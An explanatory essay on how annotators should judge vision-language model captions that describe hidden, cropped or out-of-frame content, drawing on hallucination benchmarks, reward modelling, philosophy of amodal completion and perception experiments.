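# Judging caption claims about occluded, cropped or out-of-frame content

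## Hidden, cropped and out-of-frame content in image captions

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, are commonly used to caption pictures. Their captions sometimes mention things that the picture does not contain, errors that researchers call hallucinations. To measure these errors and train models to avoid them, developers have annotators compare captions with images and mark the words that the image does not support. Much of this work is simple, as when a caption mentions a dog and there is no dog in the picture. It is harder when the picture could not show the object even if it were there, because something would hide it or it would be outside the frame.

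Captions can describe things that a picture doesn't show, with varying degrees of support. In one picture, a woman's forearm runs behind a raised cup and her hand is hidden; the caption is "she is holding a cup". In another, the frame cuts off a man in a suit at the waist, and the caption is "he is standing" or "he wears black shoes". The first caption is well supported because something must be keeping the cup in the air, and the woman's arm is most likely doing so. The man could be standing, but he could also be sitting on a bar stool. The only evidence about his shoes is the suit, and people also wear brown shoes with suits.

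Claims about hidden, cropped or out-of-frame content seem to be a minority of disputed caption claims. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), a study of errors in detailed captions, includes a check of 150 sentences labeled "contradicted". It found that 139 did conflict with the image, three were correct and conflicted only with the reference description, and eight (5.3%) were ambiguous or concerned something partly hidden. The check did not cover sentences without that label, so it gives no estimate of how often captions describe things that are not visible.

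### How content goes missing

People rarely notice how much of the objects they see is hidden. Nanay (2018), in *The Importance of Amodal Completion in Everyday Perception*, defines amodal completion as the representation of the parts of a perceived object from which the perceiver gets no sensory stimulation. For example, someone looking at a cat behind a picket fence sees a whole cat, even though the pickets hide parts of it. The visible parts on either side of a picket leave little doubt about what is behind it, but other hidden content is much harder to infer.

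The woman's hand is occluded, meaning that another object in the picture hides it, so it must lie within a limited area. The picture shows her forearm going behind the cup, the size of the region the cup covers, and no hand coming out on the far side. A viewer can therefore work out roughly where the hand is, but not exactly what it is doing. Nanay gives the example of a person with hands in pockets, where an onlooker normally has no determinate idea of how the fingers are moving. The caption "Her thumb is through the handle" requires much more than "She is holding a cup", which requires only a hand in the right place with some kind of grip.

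Every solid object in a picture also hides its own back, so nobody could consistently apply a rule that all unseen content is hallucination. Watahiki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Perception and Language*, asked people and models to choose between pairs of sentences about hidden content. One of the correct answers is that a drinking glass seems to have a back shaped much like its front. An annotator who accepted only what is visible would have to reject that answer, and would also have trouble accepting the word "cup", since no ordinary photograph shows a whole cup.

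Unlike an occluded part, a cropped part has no visible boundary on its far side. The suited man's body runs down to the lower edge of the frame, which is good evidence that it continues, but nothing visible beyond the edge limits how it continues. Film-makers exploit this, as in a scene Nanay describes from the comedy *Top Secret*. The hero, crawling through mud, comes upon a pair of Nazi boots, and the camera pulls back to show that they are empty.

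The man is cropped, but his shoes, if he is wearing any, are entirely outside the picture. Researchers do not always make this distinction. *TAO-Amodal* (2023), a benchmark for tracking objects through video, applies "out-of-frame" to objects that extend partly past the image boundary. For captions, it is more useful to call those objects cropped and reserve "out-of-frame" for objects with no part in the picture. Evidence for an out-of-frame object is indirect. It may be a shadow, a reflection, the direction of someone's gaze, or only the kind of scene, which can mislead badly. In Nanay's account, Buster Keaton's *Cops* opens with the dejected hero behind bars. The viewer assumes he is in a prison cell, but the next shot shows that the bars belong to a garden gate.

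A closed container often gives the least evidence about what it hides. A photograph of a plain shut box limits how large the contents can be and may show nothing else about them. Video can show more. Hudson and Smith (2026), in *Real-VAS*, built a video test set for tracing the outlines of hidden objects. They treat containment separately from occlusion and include three kinds of scene in which tracking the container is enough to locate what is inside. This works because each video starts with the object in full view, whereas a model with a single photograph has no earlier frame to use. Containment can also be hard to distinguish from occlusion, and the network in *Tracking through Containers and Occluders in the Wild* (2023) does so using motion, which a photograph also lacks. The raised cup occludes the hand and also hides any drink inside it if the rim blocks the camera's view, so "she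 is drinking coffee" has much weaker support than "she is holding a cup".

Hudson and Smith also call human estimates of hidden regions inaccurate and subjective, but they are referring to pixel-level outlines, and few captions depend on that much precision. People might draw the woman's hidden fingers differently and still agree that she is holding the cup.

### Truth, support and wording

An annotator can ask whether a caption's claim is true, whether the image supports it, and whether the wording marks it as an inference. These three questions are easy to confuse.

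Whether a claim is true depends on the scene the camera recorded, but the annotator usually has only the image and so can judge only whether the image supports the claim. A claim is grounded if the image itself gives adequate reason to accept it, and how much reason is adequate is disputed. A grounded claim can be false. If the cup hung from a wire for an advertising shoot and the woman's arm merely passed behind it, "she is holding a cup" would be wrong but still a sensible reading of the picture. The claim that the man was wearing black shoes may well be true, and the photographer would know, but almost nothing in the image supports it.

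One item in the test by Watahiki and colleagues shows that it can be hard to separate whether a claim is true from whether the picture supports it. The item is a drawing of a die, and the correct answer is that the drawing appears to depict a cube rather than a hexagon. One wrong completion says that the face opposite the 1 appears to carry a 6, which is where the 6 is on a standard die. Participants only had to choose the better sentence, so we can't tell from their choices whether they thought the claim about the 6 was false or just unsupported by the drawing.

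Published definitions of hallucination differ on whether to include claims that the image neither supports nor contradicts. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as content that the image contradicts or fails to support. The test set in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a study of caption training, counts a claim as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it. "He wears black shoes" is therefore a hallucination under the first definition but not the second, although people applying the two definitions could agree on everything visible in the picture. In *BalCapRL* (2026), another training method, an automatic judge accepts a claim if a person could point to the thing itself or to visible evidence that justifies it. Puddles and sheen are enough to justify calling a road wet, but "they are a family" normally fails. By that standard, the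 claim about the cup would probably pass and the claim about the shoes would probably fail.

A hedge is wording that marks uncertainty, such as "it seems" or "probably". In the sentences that Watahiki and colleagues wrote, phrases like "not visible in the photo" are used alongside "appears to be". Readers don't find this contradictory, because "appears" there indicates where the speaker's information comes from. A hedge therefore changes what the caption asserts, but not what the picture supports. For example, "perhaps he wears black shoes" is honest but tells the reader almost nothing.

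Evaluation methods handle hedges in incompatible ways. Mickus and colleagues tell annotators not to mark expressions of uncertainty. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for checking the factuality of model answers, first has a model break the text into single claims and restate any hedged claim as a direct assertion. "He is probably standing" becomes "he is standing", so the hedge is gone before anyone compares the claim with the image. Automatic word matching also ignores how a word is used. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a caption that says an empty park looks like a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon. CHAIR, a widely used metric that matches object words in the caption against a list of what is in the image, would flag "people" as a hallucination.

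### From a label to a reward

A hallucination label is an annotator's mark that a stretch of text, long or short, is not supported by the image. At the coarsest level, annotators give one verdict on a whole caption or say which of two captions is better. If a caption mentions a cup of coffee, such a judgement cannot show whether the problem was the cup or the coffee.

In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked each caption sentence as correct, incorrect or unknown, and about 104,300 sentences were marked correct or incorrect. Annotators chose "unknown" when they could not determine the answer, for example because an object was too small to recognise or the sentence described a property like smell. The benchmark leaves "unknown" sentences out of its evaluation, so if annotators marked claims about the hidden hand that way, the results do not cover such claims.

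Annotators can also work more finely, marking the exact span of words at fault. Saito and colleagues preferred sentences as their main unit because they consider span marking more subjective, and an example from Mickus and colleagues supports this. A model answered in French that a black sheep was grazing with its head lowered. All three annotators marked the answer as invention, but one marked four separate stretches, another marked two, and the third marked the whole text. The dataset preserves the disagreement by recording, for each stretch, the share of annotators who marked it.

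Labels affect captions through a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score outputs. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) describes one way to build it from span labels. Developers attach each label to the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the marked segment and train the reward model to predict labels only at those tokens. *FGAIF* (2024) does much the same with AI-generated labels on parts of sentences, using separate reward models for the existence of objects, their attributes and their relations. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the captioning model, which writes captions, receives scores and shifts towards captions that score well.

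The reward model receives the annotator's label but not the reason for it. If annotators regularly mark "she is holding a cup" as unsupported, the captioner will probably learn to mention an arm and a cup but leave out the holding. General test scores may not reveal the change. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained two scoring components on separate halves of the same collection of altered captions. The two components tied on the standard benchmark but differed by 6.4 points when judging hallucinations.

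### What each mistake costs

Rejecting well-supported inferences about unseen content makes captions less informative. *ClaimDiff-RL* compared several rewards on 160 images with human-written descriptions. When a judge gave each caption a single overall score, training quickly reduced hallucinations, but the captions became shorter and left out more facts. The study's own method, which scores individual claims, made this trade-off adjustable but did not remove it. With equal penalties for all errors, captions averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts; with the heaviest penalties on severe errors, the figures were 1.32 and 0.92. None of these counts separates unseen from visible content, so applying them to hidden hands is an inference, but a captioner under pressure to avoid risk can easily leave out whatever it would have to infer. It could also avoid errors by being vague, so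 the method penalises hedging where the image supports a definite claim.

Accepting guesses, by contrast, rewards a kind of invention that models are already prone to. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found that about half of the objects that models invented were among the ten most frequent in a standard image collection. In pictures with a dining table, nearly 60% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one. The models are old, but an annotator who accepts the black shoes because they usually go with suits is approving the same habit that leads a model to describe a fork that isn't on the table.

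Plausible errors are also the ones people tend to miss. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), participants looked at a picture of a boy and a goose. All rejected a claim about a toy gun that was not there, but only 40% rejected a description of the boy's pacifier as a blue candy. For a picture of a boat, only 20% rejected the false claim that the boat was wooden. These are single images chosen as illustrations, and participants could at least see the pacifier. When a caption describes shoes below the edge of the frame, the annotator has nothing to check the claim against.

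## Philosophical arguments about knowing the hidden part of an object

An annotator who reads "she is holding a cup" cannot look behind the cup to check. Philosophers who study knowledge have asked what a person can know about the part of an object they cannot see. They write about people looking at pumpkins, dogs and mountains, not about captions, so any lesson for annotators is an inference from their views. Knowledge is also a higher standard than annotators need, because only true claims can be known and a grounded caption can turn out to be wrong.

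### Why completion seems to give knowledge

Helton and Nanay (2019), in *Amodal Completion and Knowledge*, describe a large pumpkin behind a fence, with a vertical slat covering its middle. A viewer takes it to be one whole pumpkin and would be very surprised if removing the slat revealed two pieces joined by piano wire. The viewer also believes that the pumpkin is roughly spherical, although the slat hides part of the front and the front hides the back. Helton and Nanay argue that such beliefs can be knowledge, and that completion itself can make them knowledge.

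Helton and Nanay argue that completion can give knowledge. If it never did, nobody would know that the things around them have backs, or that each is one whole object, because almost everything in view is partly hidden. Many other beliefs depend on these. Someone who does not know where one object stops and the next begins can hardly know that there are three objects on a table, or that they could lift one of them. Yet people surely know a great deal about the rough shape, size and unity of nearby objects. Helton and Nanay add that foundationalism, the widely held theory that knowledge of the world rests on beliefs that perception directly supports, would also be in trouble if completion never gave knowledge. Without completion, there would be too few such beliefs to support the rest.

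The argument is convincing about how much people know, but less convincing about where that knowledge comes from, since it might come from something other than completion. It also covers only coarse facts, because people would still have their everyday knowledge even if nobody could tell what colour the far side of a pumpkin was. For captions, it supports treating the cup as a whole cup and the woman's arm as continuing behind it. It doesn't support "her thumb is through the handle", or the claim that the cropped man's shoes are black, since the shoes are not a hidden part of anything in the picture.

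### The gash on the far side

Helton and Nanay then use the pumpkin example to argue against two conditions that many epistemologists place on knowledge. Both conditions refer to possible worlds, which are ways things could have been. A possible world is near if it differs little from the actual one.

A belief formed by some method is sensitive if, in the nearest possible worlds where it is false, the same method would not lead the person to hold it. A belief is safe if it is true in all or nearly all of the nearby worlds where the person forms it by that method.

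Ordinary seeing easily passes the sensitivity test. Someone looks into a bowl and believes the marbles in it are black. If somebody had painted them blue, they would have looked blue, and the viewer would not have believed they were black. The test keeps the lighting and viewpoint fixed, so it doesn't matter that blue marbles might look black in the dark.

The belief that the pumpkin is roughly spherical, by contrast, is not sensitive, even though Helton and Nanay count it as knowledge. Suppose the pumpkin is growing in a typical patch and nobody is about to harvest it. In the nearest worlds where it isn't roughly spherical, rot, injury or odd growth has left it with a large gash or deformity. Worlds where someone has chopped it up are further away. Most of the pumpkin's surface is out of view, so the gash or deformity probably would be too. The viewer would then complete the pumpkin as before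 and still believe it was roughly spherical.

Helton and Nanay argue that the belief is not safe either. In a small but significant share of near worlds the pumpkin is deformed, and in most of those the viewer doesn't notice. A defender of safety could require only that the belief be true in most near worlds, and it would meet that condition. Helton and Nanay reject this weaker condition because it would imply that people can know their lottery tickets will lose just by considering the odds, which many philosophers deny.

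The case against sensitivity is more secure than the case against safety, which depends on how common badly deformed pumpkins are. In a field where the farmer removes them early, the belief might well be safe. Their frequency makes no difference to sensitivity, because even if only one pumpkin in a million had a gash on its far side, the viewer would still miss that one. The problem also arises for beliefs that aren't about hidden surfaces. A person who left ice cubes in the sun all afternoon knows that they have melted, but would believe the same if by some fluke they had not.

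A sensitivity rule would have annotators accept a claim only if the picture would have looked different had the claim been false. This would exclude nearly every completion. If the woman's cup hung from an advertiser's wire, the photograph would look the same, so "she is holding a cup" fails. The claim that the cup has a back also fails, as it would under a ban on all unseen content.

A safety rule is closer to what a sensible annotator would do. Under this rule, a claim passes if it would be true in nearly all of the realistic situations that could have produced the picture. The woman is holding the cup in nearly all of them. The cropped man is sitting on a bar stool in some, and wearing brown shoes in many. But the lottery problem applies here too. If a photograph shows someone with a lottery ticket, the caption "a ticket that will not win the jackpot" is almost certain to be true, but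 nothing in the photograph makes it more likely. An annotator who considers only how likely a claim is would have to accept it.

### The dog and the blob

In *Epistemic Elitism and Other Minds*, Elijah Chudnoff (2018) agrees that people know a lot about hidden parts but denies that completion justifies their beliefs. Chudnoff starts by distinguishing immediate from mediate justification. A driver who sees a red light has immediate justification for believing that there is a red light ahead, because this justification doesn't depend on justification for any other belief. If a passenger has said that any red light will make them miss a meeting, the driver also has mediate justification for believing that they will miss it, because this justification depends partly on what the passenger said.

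Chudnoff then compares a dog whose middle is behind a bar with a random blob that has one part behind a square. In both cases the viewer's experience represents the hidden part as continuing in one particular way. Chudnoff judges that the viewer has justification for believing this about the dog but not about the blob. Chudnoff (2017), in *The epistemic significance of perceptual learning*, writes that suspending judgement would be unreasonable about the dog but reasonable about the blob. A viewer who formed a belief about the blob anyway might have an excuse but would not have a justification.

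Completion takes place in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Chudnoff's explanation is that viewers have background information about how dogs are shaped and none about how random blobs are shaped. They can take their experience at face value without consciously reasoning from this information, but the resulting belief is justified only because they have that information.

Chudnoff holds that an experience can justify a claim by itself only if it seems to make the viewer aware of the claim's truth-maker, the piece of reality that makes the claim true. The viewer seems to see the dog's tail, which makes it true that the dog has a tail, but does not seem to see the dog's middle, so the experience alone does not justify a claim about the middle. He applies the same requirement to things in plain view. If a distant person looks like a speck on the horizon, the experience may justify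 only the belief that something is there. He calls this theory presentational conservatism, and O'Callaghan and Chudnoff's *Amodal Completion and Presentational Conservatism* (2024) examines how it relates to completion.

*The real epistemic significance of perceptual learning* (Brogaard and Gatzia, 2018) reaches the same verdict about a man sitting with his legs hidden under a table. A viewer perceives a man, not just the top half of one, and is justified in believing that he has legs, but partly because most people have legs. Brogaard and Gatzia disagree with Chudnoff about what enables an experience to justify a belief unaided, so their agreement about the legs doesn't depend on Chudnoff's theory of truth-makers. In their view, the viewer must feel that the experience is so solid that it would persist even if they learned it was misleading, as when two equal lines still look unequal after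 someone has measured them. The same reasoning lets an annotator accept that a man cropped at the waist has legs, but knowing that most people have legs doesn't help the annotator decide whether he is standing.

Helton and Nanay reply to Chudnoff by imagining a typical person transplanted to a place full of unfamiliar blobs. This person would complete the blobs systematically and come to believe, for instance, that one of them is a single whole blob or that there are two blobs to the left. On Chudnoff's view, none of these beliefs would be knowledge. Helton and Nanay find that hard to accept and consider it ad hoc unless there is an independent reason for it. They allow that background beliefs can improve completion but deny that completion requires them.

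The reply is weaker than it looks, because the newcomer knows from a lifetime of seeing solid objects that they rarely stop exactly where something else begins to cover them. This is also background information, though not about blobs, and Chudnoff could widen his account to include it. The two sides' examples also test different claims. Chudnoff's concerns the particular way the hidden part of the blob continues, while Helton and Nanay's concern whether the blob is one thing and roughly how big it is. A viewer might easily know that a blob is a single object without knowing how its outline runs behind the square.

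The positions have since come closer together, and both sides now give background knowledge a role in justifying completions of hands, cups and other familiar things. In *Against the Very Idea of a Perceptual Belief*, Helton and Nanay (2023) argue that background knowledge almost always guides completion in everyday scenes, and that the justification for a completion depends on it. How someone completes a cat behind a fence depends on the cats they have seen before. The empty boots in *Top Secret* mislead viewers because such boots usually have soldiers in them. Helton and Nanay conclude that beliefs are more or less perceptual, with no clean division between perceptual beliefs and other beliefs.

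If that is right, whether an annotator should accept a completion depends on what the annotator knows about that kind of object. The "unknown" label that Saito and colleagues offered their annotators let them suspend judgement. By Chudnoff's reasoning, that label would suit a sentence about the exact shape of the blob's hidden part, but not one about the dog's middle.

Annotators also know different things. In a post from The Brains Blog's *Forming Impressions* series, Chudnoff discusses a birdwatcher who recognises an American robin from features such as its black head and broken white eye ring. A novice would see the same features but not know what they indicate. Suppose a branch hides the bird's breast and a caption describes it as orange. The birdwatcher has good reason to accept this and the novice does not, so they could give different labels without either being mistaken. Instructions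 for both of them would have to state whose knowledge to use when judging the caption.

Chudnoff adds that the birdwatcher does not need to have formed the general belief that American robins have these features, because past experience of robins can take its place. An annotator may therefore have a good reason for a label without being able to state it. A project that accepted only the completions annotators could defend in writing would probably reject some sound ones.

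### Seeing a part and being aware of it

The hidden backs of objects are one reason to think that telling annotators to accept only what they can see would exclude too much. Lande (2021) gives another in *Seeing and visual reference*. When a mountain ridge passes behind a lamppost, the viewer experiences the ridge as continuing smoothly, not as rising to a sharp peak or dropping into a valley that the post happens to cover exactly. More often than not, this experience is accurate.

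Lande argues that the viewer is visually aware of the hidden stretch of ridge without seeing it. He develops the argument with a bent wire partly covered by a notecard. People can visually represent features of the covered section, such as its curve, and in doing so can be aware of that particular section, not just of the wire having some hidden section. But they cannot see it, because the card is in the way, so Lande concludes that people can be visually aware of things they do not see. To support the claim that people can visually represent hidden features, he cites an experiment in which people judged whether a partly hidden figure was thick or thin. They did worse when the experimenters drew lines over its hidden sides, although the lines covered nothing visible.

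Chudnoff uses "sees" and "is visually aware of" to mean the same thing, so he would say that the viewer is not visually aware of the hidden stretch. The disagreement is partly about words, since both deny that the viewer sees it. Bower, in *Do We Visually Experience Objects' Occluded Parts?*, objects to the more basic assumption that people visually experience hidden parts at all, and finds the arguments for it unconvincing. Lande is cautious about the backs of solid objects. He thinks the evidence is strongest for outlines and surfaces that face the viewer, and that too few experiments have been done to say whether seeing something as a cube normally involves representing its back as square.

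Lande's distinction explains why "only what you can see" is a poor instruction. An annotator who takes it literally will reject the hidden stretch of ridge, while one who goes by visual experience will accept it. "Only what you are visually aware of" would not be a usable replacement, because in Lande's sense a person is visually aware only of things that exist. If the pumpkin is really two pieces and some piano wire, there is no hidden middle to be aware of, and an annotator cannot tell this from the photograph alone. Lande is also explaining how experience can be about a hidden thing, not whether the viewer has good enough reason to believe what the experience represents.

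### What vision completes without knowledge

The source of the reason depends partly on the type of completion. Briscoe (2011), in *Mental Imagery and the Varieties of Amodal Perception*, argues that psychologists and philosophers have grouped different processes under one name. The visual system produces stimulus-driven completion from visible edges and depth cues, whatever the viewer believes, while knowledge-driven completion depends on recognising the object.

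Briscoe illustrates stimulus-driven completion with a partly covered shape placed among regular octagons. The surrounding shapes suggest that it is an octagon too, but viewers see it as continuing into a lopsided figure, even if they believe it is an octagon. Brogaard and Gatzia conclude from the same picture that completion does not work by choosing the most likely shape. Briscoe illustrates knowledge-driven completion with a horse whose front half is behind a rectangle. Viewers rule out that the rectangle hides the front of an armadillo or a speedboat, but they can do so only because they recognise the visible half as part of a horse.

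Both processes contribute to a caption as simple as "she is holding a cup". The edges of the woman's forearm stop where they meet the cup, which is enough for vision to continue the arm behind it. The viewer knows from human anatomy that the arm ends in a hand, and infers that the hand is gripping the cup because an unsupported cup would fall.

Stimulus-driven completions should be much the same for all annotators with normal vision, and instructions could only tell annotators what to do with the impression, not remove it. But this agreement is weak evidence that the completion is correct. A whole team would see the lopsided figure, even though the surrounding octagons are a reason to doubt it. Experience can also be more definite than the picture. *Amodal completion and relationalism* (Nanay, 2022) shows a rectangle that could be hiding either of two shapes, and nothing visible shows which.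 Viewers can switch their experience from one shape to the other. If a caption named one of the shapes, an annotator who happened to be seeing it that way might accept a claim that the picture does not support.

Some beliefs about hidden parts involve no visual impression of the part. In Briscoe's example, he sees rust on the near side of a neighbour's car. Assuming that weather rarely damages only one side of a car, he can infer that there is rust somewhere on the far side too, without having to picture it. He can also infer that a painting is signed on the back if he believes that the artist signed it and sees no signature on the front.

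Many disputed captions are more like these inferences than like the pumpkin case. The rust claim rests on something visible and a fairly dependable assumption, and it specifies only that there is rust "somewhere". The signature claim depends on being told that the artist signed the work, which an annotator with only a photograph would not know. Like the rust claim, "He wears black shoes" is an inference from something visible, a suit, to something out of view, but it relies on an assumption with many more exceptions and specifies a colour.

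## Experiments on how people complete hidden objects and cropped scenes

Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief about the hidden part of an object. Psychologists have run experiments on what people take the hidden part to be like, and why. These experiments have used brain scans, drawings, magic tricks and ratings of photographs, but hardly any captions. Participants judged written statements in only one of the experiments below, and only as an attention check. Applying the results to annotators is therefore an inference.

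### Contours, symmetry and familiarity

When one object partly hides another, their outlines meet in T-shaped junctions. The front object's edge forms the crossbar of the T, and the edge of the object behind forms the stem. *Amodal Completion Revisited* (Gerbino, 2020) uses five red squares to demonstrate how much these junctions matter. Alone, they look like five squares, but with black rectangles placed against them, they look like the visible parts of a capital E or of a tall rectangle, depending on how the black rectangles are arranged. The red squares stay the same, but the black rectangles change which edges seem to belong to the red surface and which to something in front of it.

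Theories differ on how the interrupted edges continue behind the front object. *Amodal completion across the brain* (Thielen, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) divides them into local and global accounts. On local accounts, contours carry on smoothly, and two separated edges join if a smooth curve that bends in only one direction can connect them. On global accounts, viewers favour the simplest and most regular whole shape, which is often symmetrical. Both predict that a half-covered circle will look round. Their predictions differ for a shape that has a bump on each of its three visible sides and a covered fourth side, where smooth continuation gives no bump and symmetry gives one. Many experiments, though not all, have found that viewers favour the symmetrical completion in such cases.

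Sometimes the visible part of an object suggests only the general character of the hidden part. Scherzer and Faul (2019), in *From Michotte Until Today*, discuss a random jagged shape partly covered by a rectangle. Two different jagged outlines seem plausible as the hidden part, but a third, whose edges have clearly different lengths from the visible ones, does not. By the same reasoning, an annotator could accept that a hedge continues raggedly behind a parked car without accepting any particular description of its hidden outline.

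Familiarity with an object also influences how people complete it, which Briscoe called knowledge-driven completion. Explicit training can change which completion people prefer, especially where smooth continuation and symmetry conflict. The behavioural studies covered by Thielen, Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, suggest that completion takes 200 to 400 milliseconds in flat pictures, and infants of about four months already do it. An annotator who looks at the picture first will therefore have completed many of its objects before reading the caption.

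### Bananas and apples in the scanner

In everyday scenes, structure and knowledge usually suggest the same completion, so their effects are hard to tell apart. The 2024 study by Thielen and colleagues separated them with pictures of ten fruits and vegetables. In each picture, a black bar hid the middle and left two ends showing, which could belong to one long object or to two short ones with a gap between them.

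For a banana, carrot, cucumber, courgette or leek, continuing the contours gives one long object, which is also what people expect from experience. For an apple, orange, lemon, kiwi or tomato, the visible ends were too far apart to belong to one normal fruit. Continuing the contours gives a single stretched fruit, while experience suggests two ordinary ones.

The researchers measured the completions indirectly, using repetition suppression, in which brain regions respond less to a picture that repeats the one before it. Thirty-four people in a scanner saw a covered fruit for half a second and then, after a fifth of a second, an uncovered version that was either long or in two short pieces. If a region responded less to the long version, it had presumably already represented the covered fruit as long.

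Both cues had an effect in the lateral occipital complex, a region involved in recognising objects. On the study's scale, the average response was 1.13 when the second picture fitted the contours and 1.22 when it did not. It was 1.14 when the picture fitted knowledge of the object and 1.21 when it did not. The response was highest, at 1.30, for pairs that violated both expectations, such as those with stubby bananas. The other three combinations fell between 1.12 and 1.15 and did not differ reliably. The researchers found no effect of either cue in early visual cortex, which handles simpler features such as edges, although some earlier studies using line drawings had found signs of completion there.

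This is good evidence that both structure and knowledge affect how people complete ordinary objects. It doesn't show which has more influence when they conflict, because stretched apples and pairs of normal apples produced nearly the same response. It's also unclear why pictures that fitted both cues didn't reduce the response further than pictures that fitted only one, as they had in an earlier study of brain waves with the same fruit. The response doesn't simply track how odd a picture looks either, because short bananas stood out in the scanner even though people in the earlier study had rated stretched apples as stranger.

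At 16 points in this study's session, participants could be shown a written statement that one of the pictures they had just seen was of a short or a long fruit of a given kind. They pressed a button to say whether it was correct. They averaged 81%, and the lowest score was 50%, the level expected from guessing. The pictures were no longer on the screen, so the task tested attention and memory, not whether a picture gave good reason to believe something about a part hidden by the bar.

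### Completion that defies knowledge

People sometimes complete an object in a way they know to be wrong. In a demonstration named after the psychologist Albert Michotte, the viewer starts with a triangle whose outline is broken or irregular in the middle, then lays a pencil across the faulty part. The triangle now looks whole and regular, even though the viewer has just seen the fault. Gerbino concludes that completion should not be defined as perceiving the hidden parts of objects. No information from those parts reaches the eye, so perceiving them would be extrasensory. People complete the object that the visible parts suggest, whether or not that object is actually there.

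Magicians rely on people's tendency to complete hidden objects. Ekroll, De Bruyckere and colleagues (2018), in *Never Repeat the Same Trick Twice—Unless it is Cognitively Impenetrable*, showed 40 people videos of eight tricks, three times each, and asked after every showing how the trick worked. Four tricks depended on completion and four mainly on drawing attention away from something in plain view, such as a cigarette dropping into the magician's lap. After three showings, at most 19% of participants had solved any given completion trick, while at least 42% had solved each of the others.

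The completion tricks might simply have been harder to solve, and the magician knew what the researchers expected to find. To control for difficulty, Ekroll and colleagues compared two tricks of each kind that between 5% and 10% of people had solved at first. Repetition still helped much more with the attention tricks. Looking again helps people notice something they missed, but it does little to correct a wrong impression of what is behind an object.

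People also make the opposite error and perceive the space behind an object as empty. Svalebjørg, Øhrn and Ekroll (2020) studied this compelling impression in *The Illusion of Absence in Magic Tricks* and found that tricks using it remained very hard to solve after repeated showings. *The illusory perception of occluded space as empty* (2025) reports that the illusion depends on how much of the scene the front object covers. If a caption mentions a chair behind an open door and the picture shows no sign of one, an annotator should reject the claim for lack of evidence, but should not treat a strong feeling that nothing is there as evidence that the chair is absent.

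How people experience the hidden part of an object can also differ from what they believe about it. In *The three rules of mountaineering and amodal volume completion* (2025), participants drew the unseen part of a mountain, once from what they knew and once from their visual impression. Individual drawings varied a lot, but on average people drew the hidden part lower when they went by impression. Both averages put a second peak too low, and the average based on impression was further off. An annotator might therefore answer differently when asked how the hidden part looks than when asked what is probably there.

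People can have a compelling impression of a hidden shape without being confident in it. *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* (Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz, 2026) reports three experiments in which people made a visual judgement and then rated their confidence in it. The objects were intact, had a piece cut out, or were partly hidden. People are known to be highly confident about what they fill in at gaps in their own vision, but in these experiments they had low confidence for partly hidden objects. Annotators may be less sure of a completed shape than the magic tricks suggest, at least when someone asks them how sure they are.

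### The missing eye

Some researchers doubt that people perceptually complete everything they take to be hidden. Gerbino, following the psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa, accepts that when half of a face is covered, viewers extend its visible outline behind the cover. He denies that they complete the hidden eye, because no part of it is visible. He makes the same point with a checkerboard that has one whole square covered. The neighbouring squares seem to join up behind the cover and form a cross, even though continuing the pattern would put a square of the other colour there.

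Scherzer and Faul agree about the face. A viewer can have a clear idea, based on knowledge, that an eye, an eyebrow and an area of skin are missing from view, but they consider this imagination. They argue that completed parts do not include visible surface features such as colour or texture. In their 2019 review, Thielen and colleagues are less definite. They use "completion" for all such cases but suggest that "amodal presence" might be a better term for a partly hidden face, since the experience of the hidden part is weaker than with a straight contour.

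The fruit experiment shows that knowledge can influence the shape people give to a partly visible object, but it doesn't settle whether they perceive a separate feature that is entirely out of view.

The same distinction applies to the woman with the raised cup. If Gerbino, Scherzer and Faul are right, viewers complete her forearm the way they complete the outline of the face, but they only imagine or infer her hand when they accept "she is holding a cup".

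Whether people perceive or imagine a hidden part is a poor guide to whether the picture supports a caption's claim about it. Almost everyone with one visible eye has another, so "she has two eyes" is a safe claim about a half-covered face, not a hallucination, even if nobody perceives the second eye. "She is winking" is not safe, although a viewer can imagine it just as easily. Perceiving a hidden part doesn't make a claim about it safe either, since viewers perceive Michotte's triangle as whole when it is not.

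Such a test would also be hard for annotators to apply. Gerbino recalls that the psychologist Kurt Koffka wrote about a witness in court who must answer questions about a revolver that may have been under a book on a table. Another psychologist, Wolfgang Metzger, thought a courtroom was an unnatural setting because it forces people to separate "what certainly was perceived from what was only suspected". Annotators have to make a similar distinction for every sentence of a caption.

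### Remembering more than the photograph showed

These studies mostly concern single objects. *Electroencephalographic Responses to the Number of Objects* (2025) notes that researchers understand less about how people complete whole scenes. Much of what they know about the edges of pictures comes from memory tests.

In 1989 Helene Intraub and Michael Richardson reported that people remembered more of a photographed scene than the photograph had shown. Hall and Geng (2024) recount in *Object-based attention during scene perception elicits boundary contraction in memory* that many later studies have found this error, which is called boundary extension. People who draw a close-up from memory often make the object too small and add background around it. In another test, people see the same photograph twice, with a short interruption in between, and often say the second view is closer because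 they remember the first as having shown more.

Czigler, Intraub and Stefanics (2013), in *Prediction Beyond the Borders*, describe a two-stage explanation. While people look at a photograph, they automatically form an idea of how its surfaces and surroundings continue beyond the frame. They make no error at this stage because they can still see where the picture ends. Once the picture has gone, they remember both what they saw and what they added, but can't fully tell the two apart, so at the test they accept some of the added part as something they saw. This can happen after the picture disappears for only about 42 milliseconds.

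The same study used a known asymmetry to find out how quickly the error affects a comparison. People rate a close view followed by a slightly wider one as more similar than the same two pictures in the reverse order, because their memory of the close view has widened. Czigler and colleagues recorded brain waves from 23 students and found that responses to the two orders already differed about 265 milliseconds after the second picture appeared.

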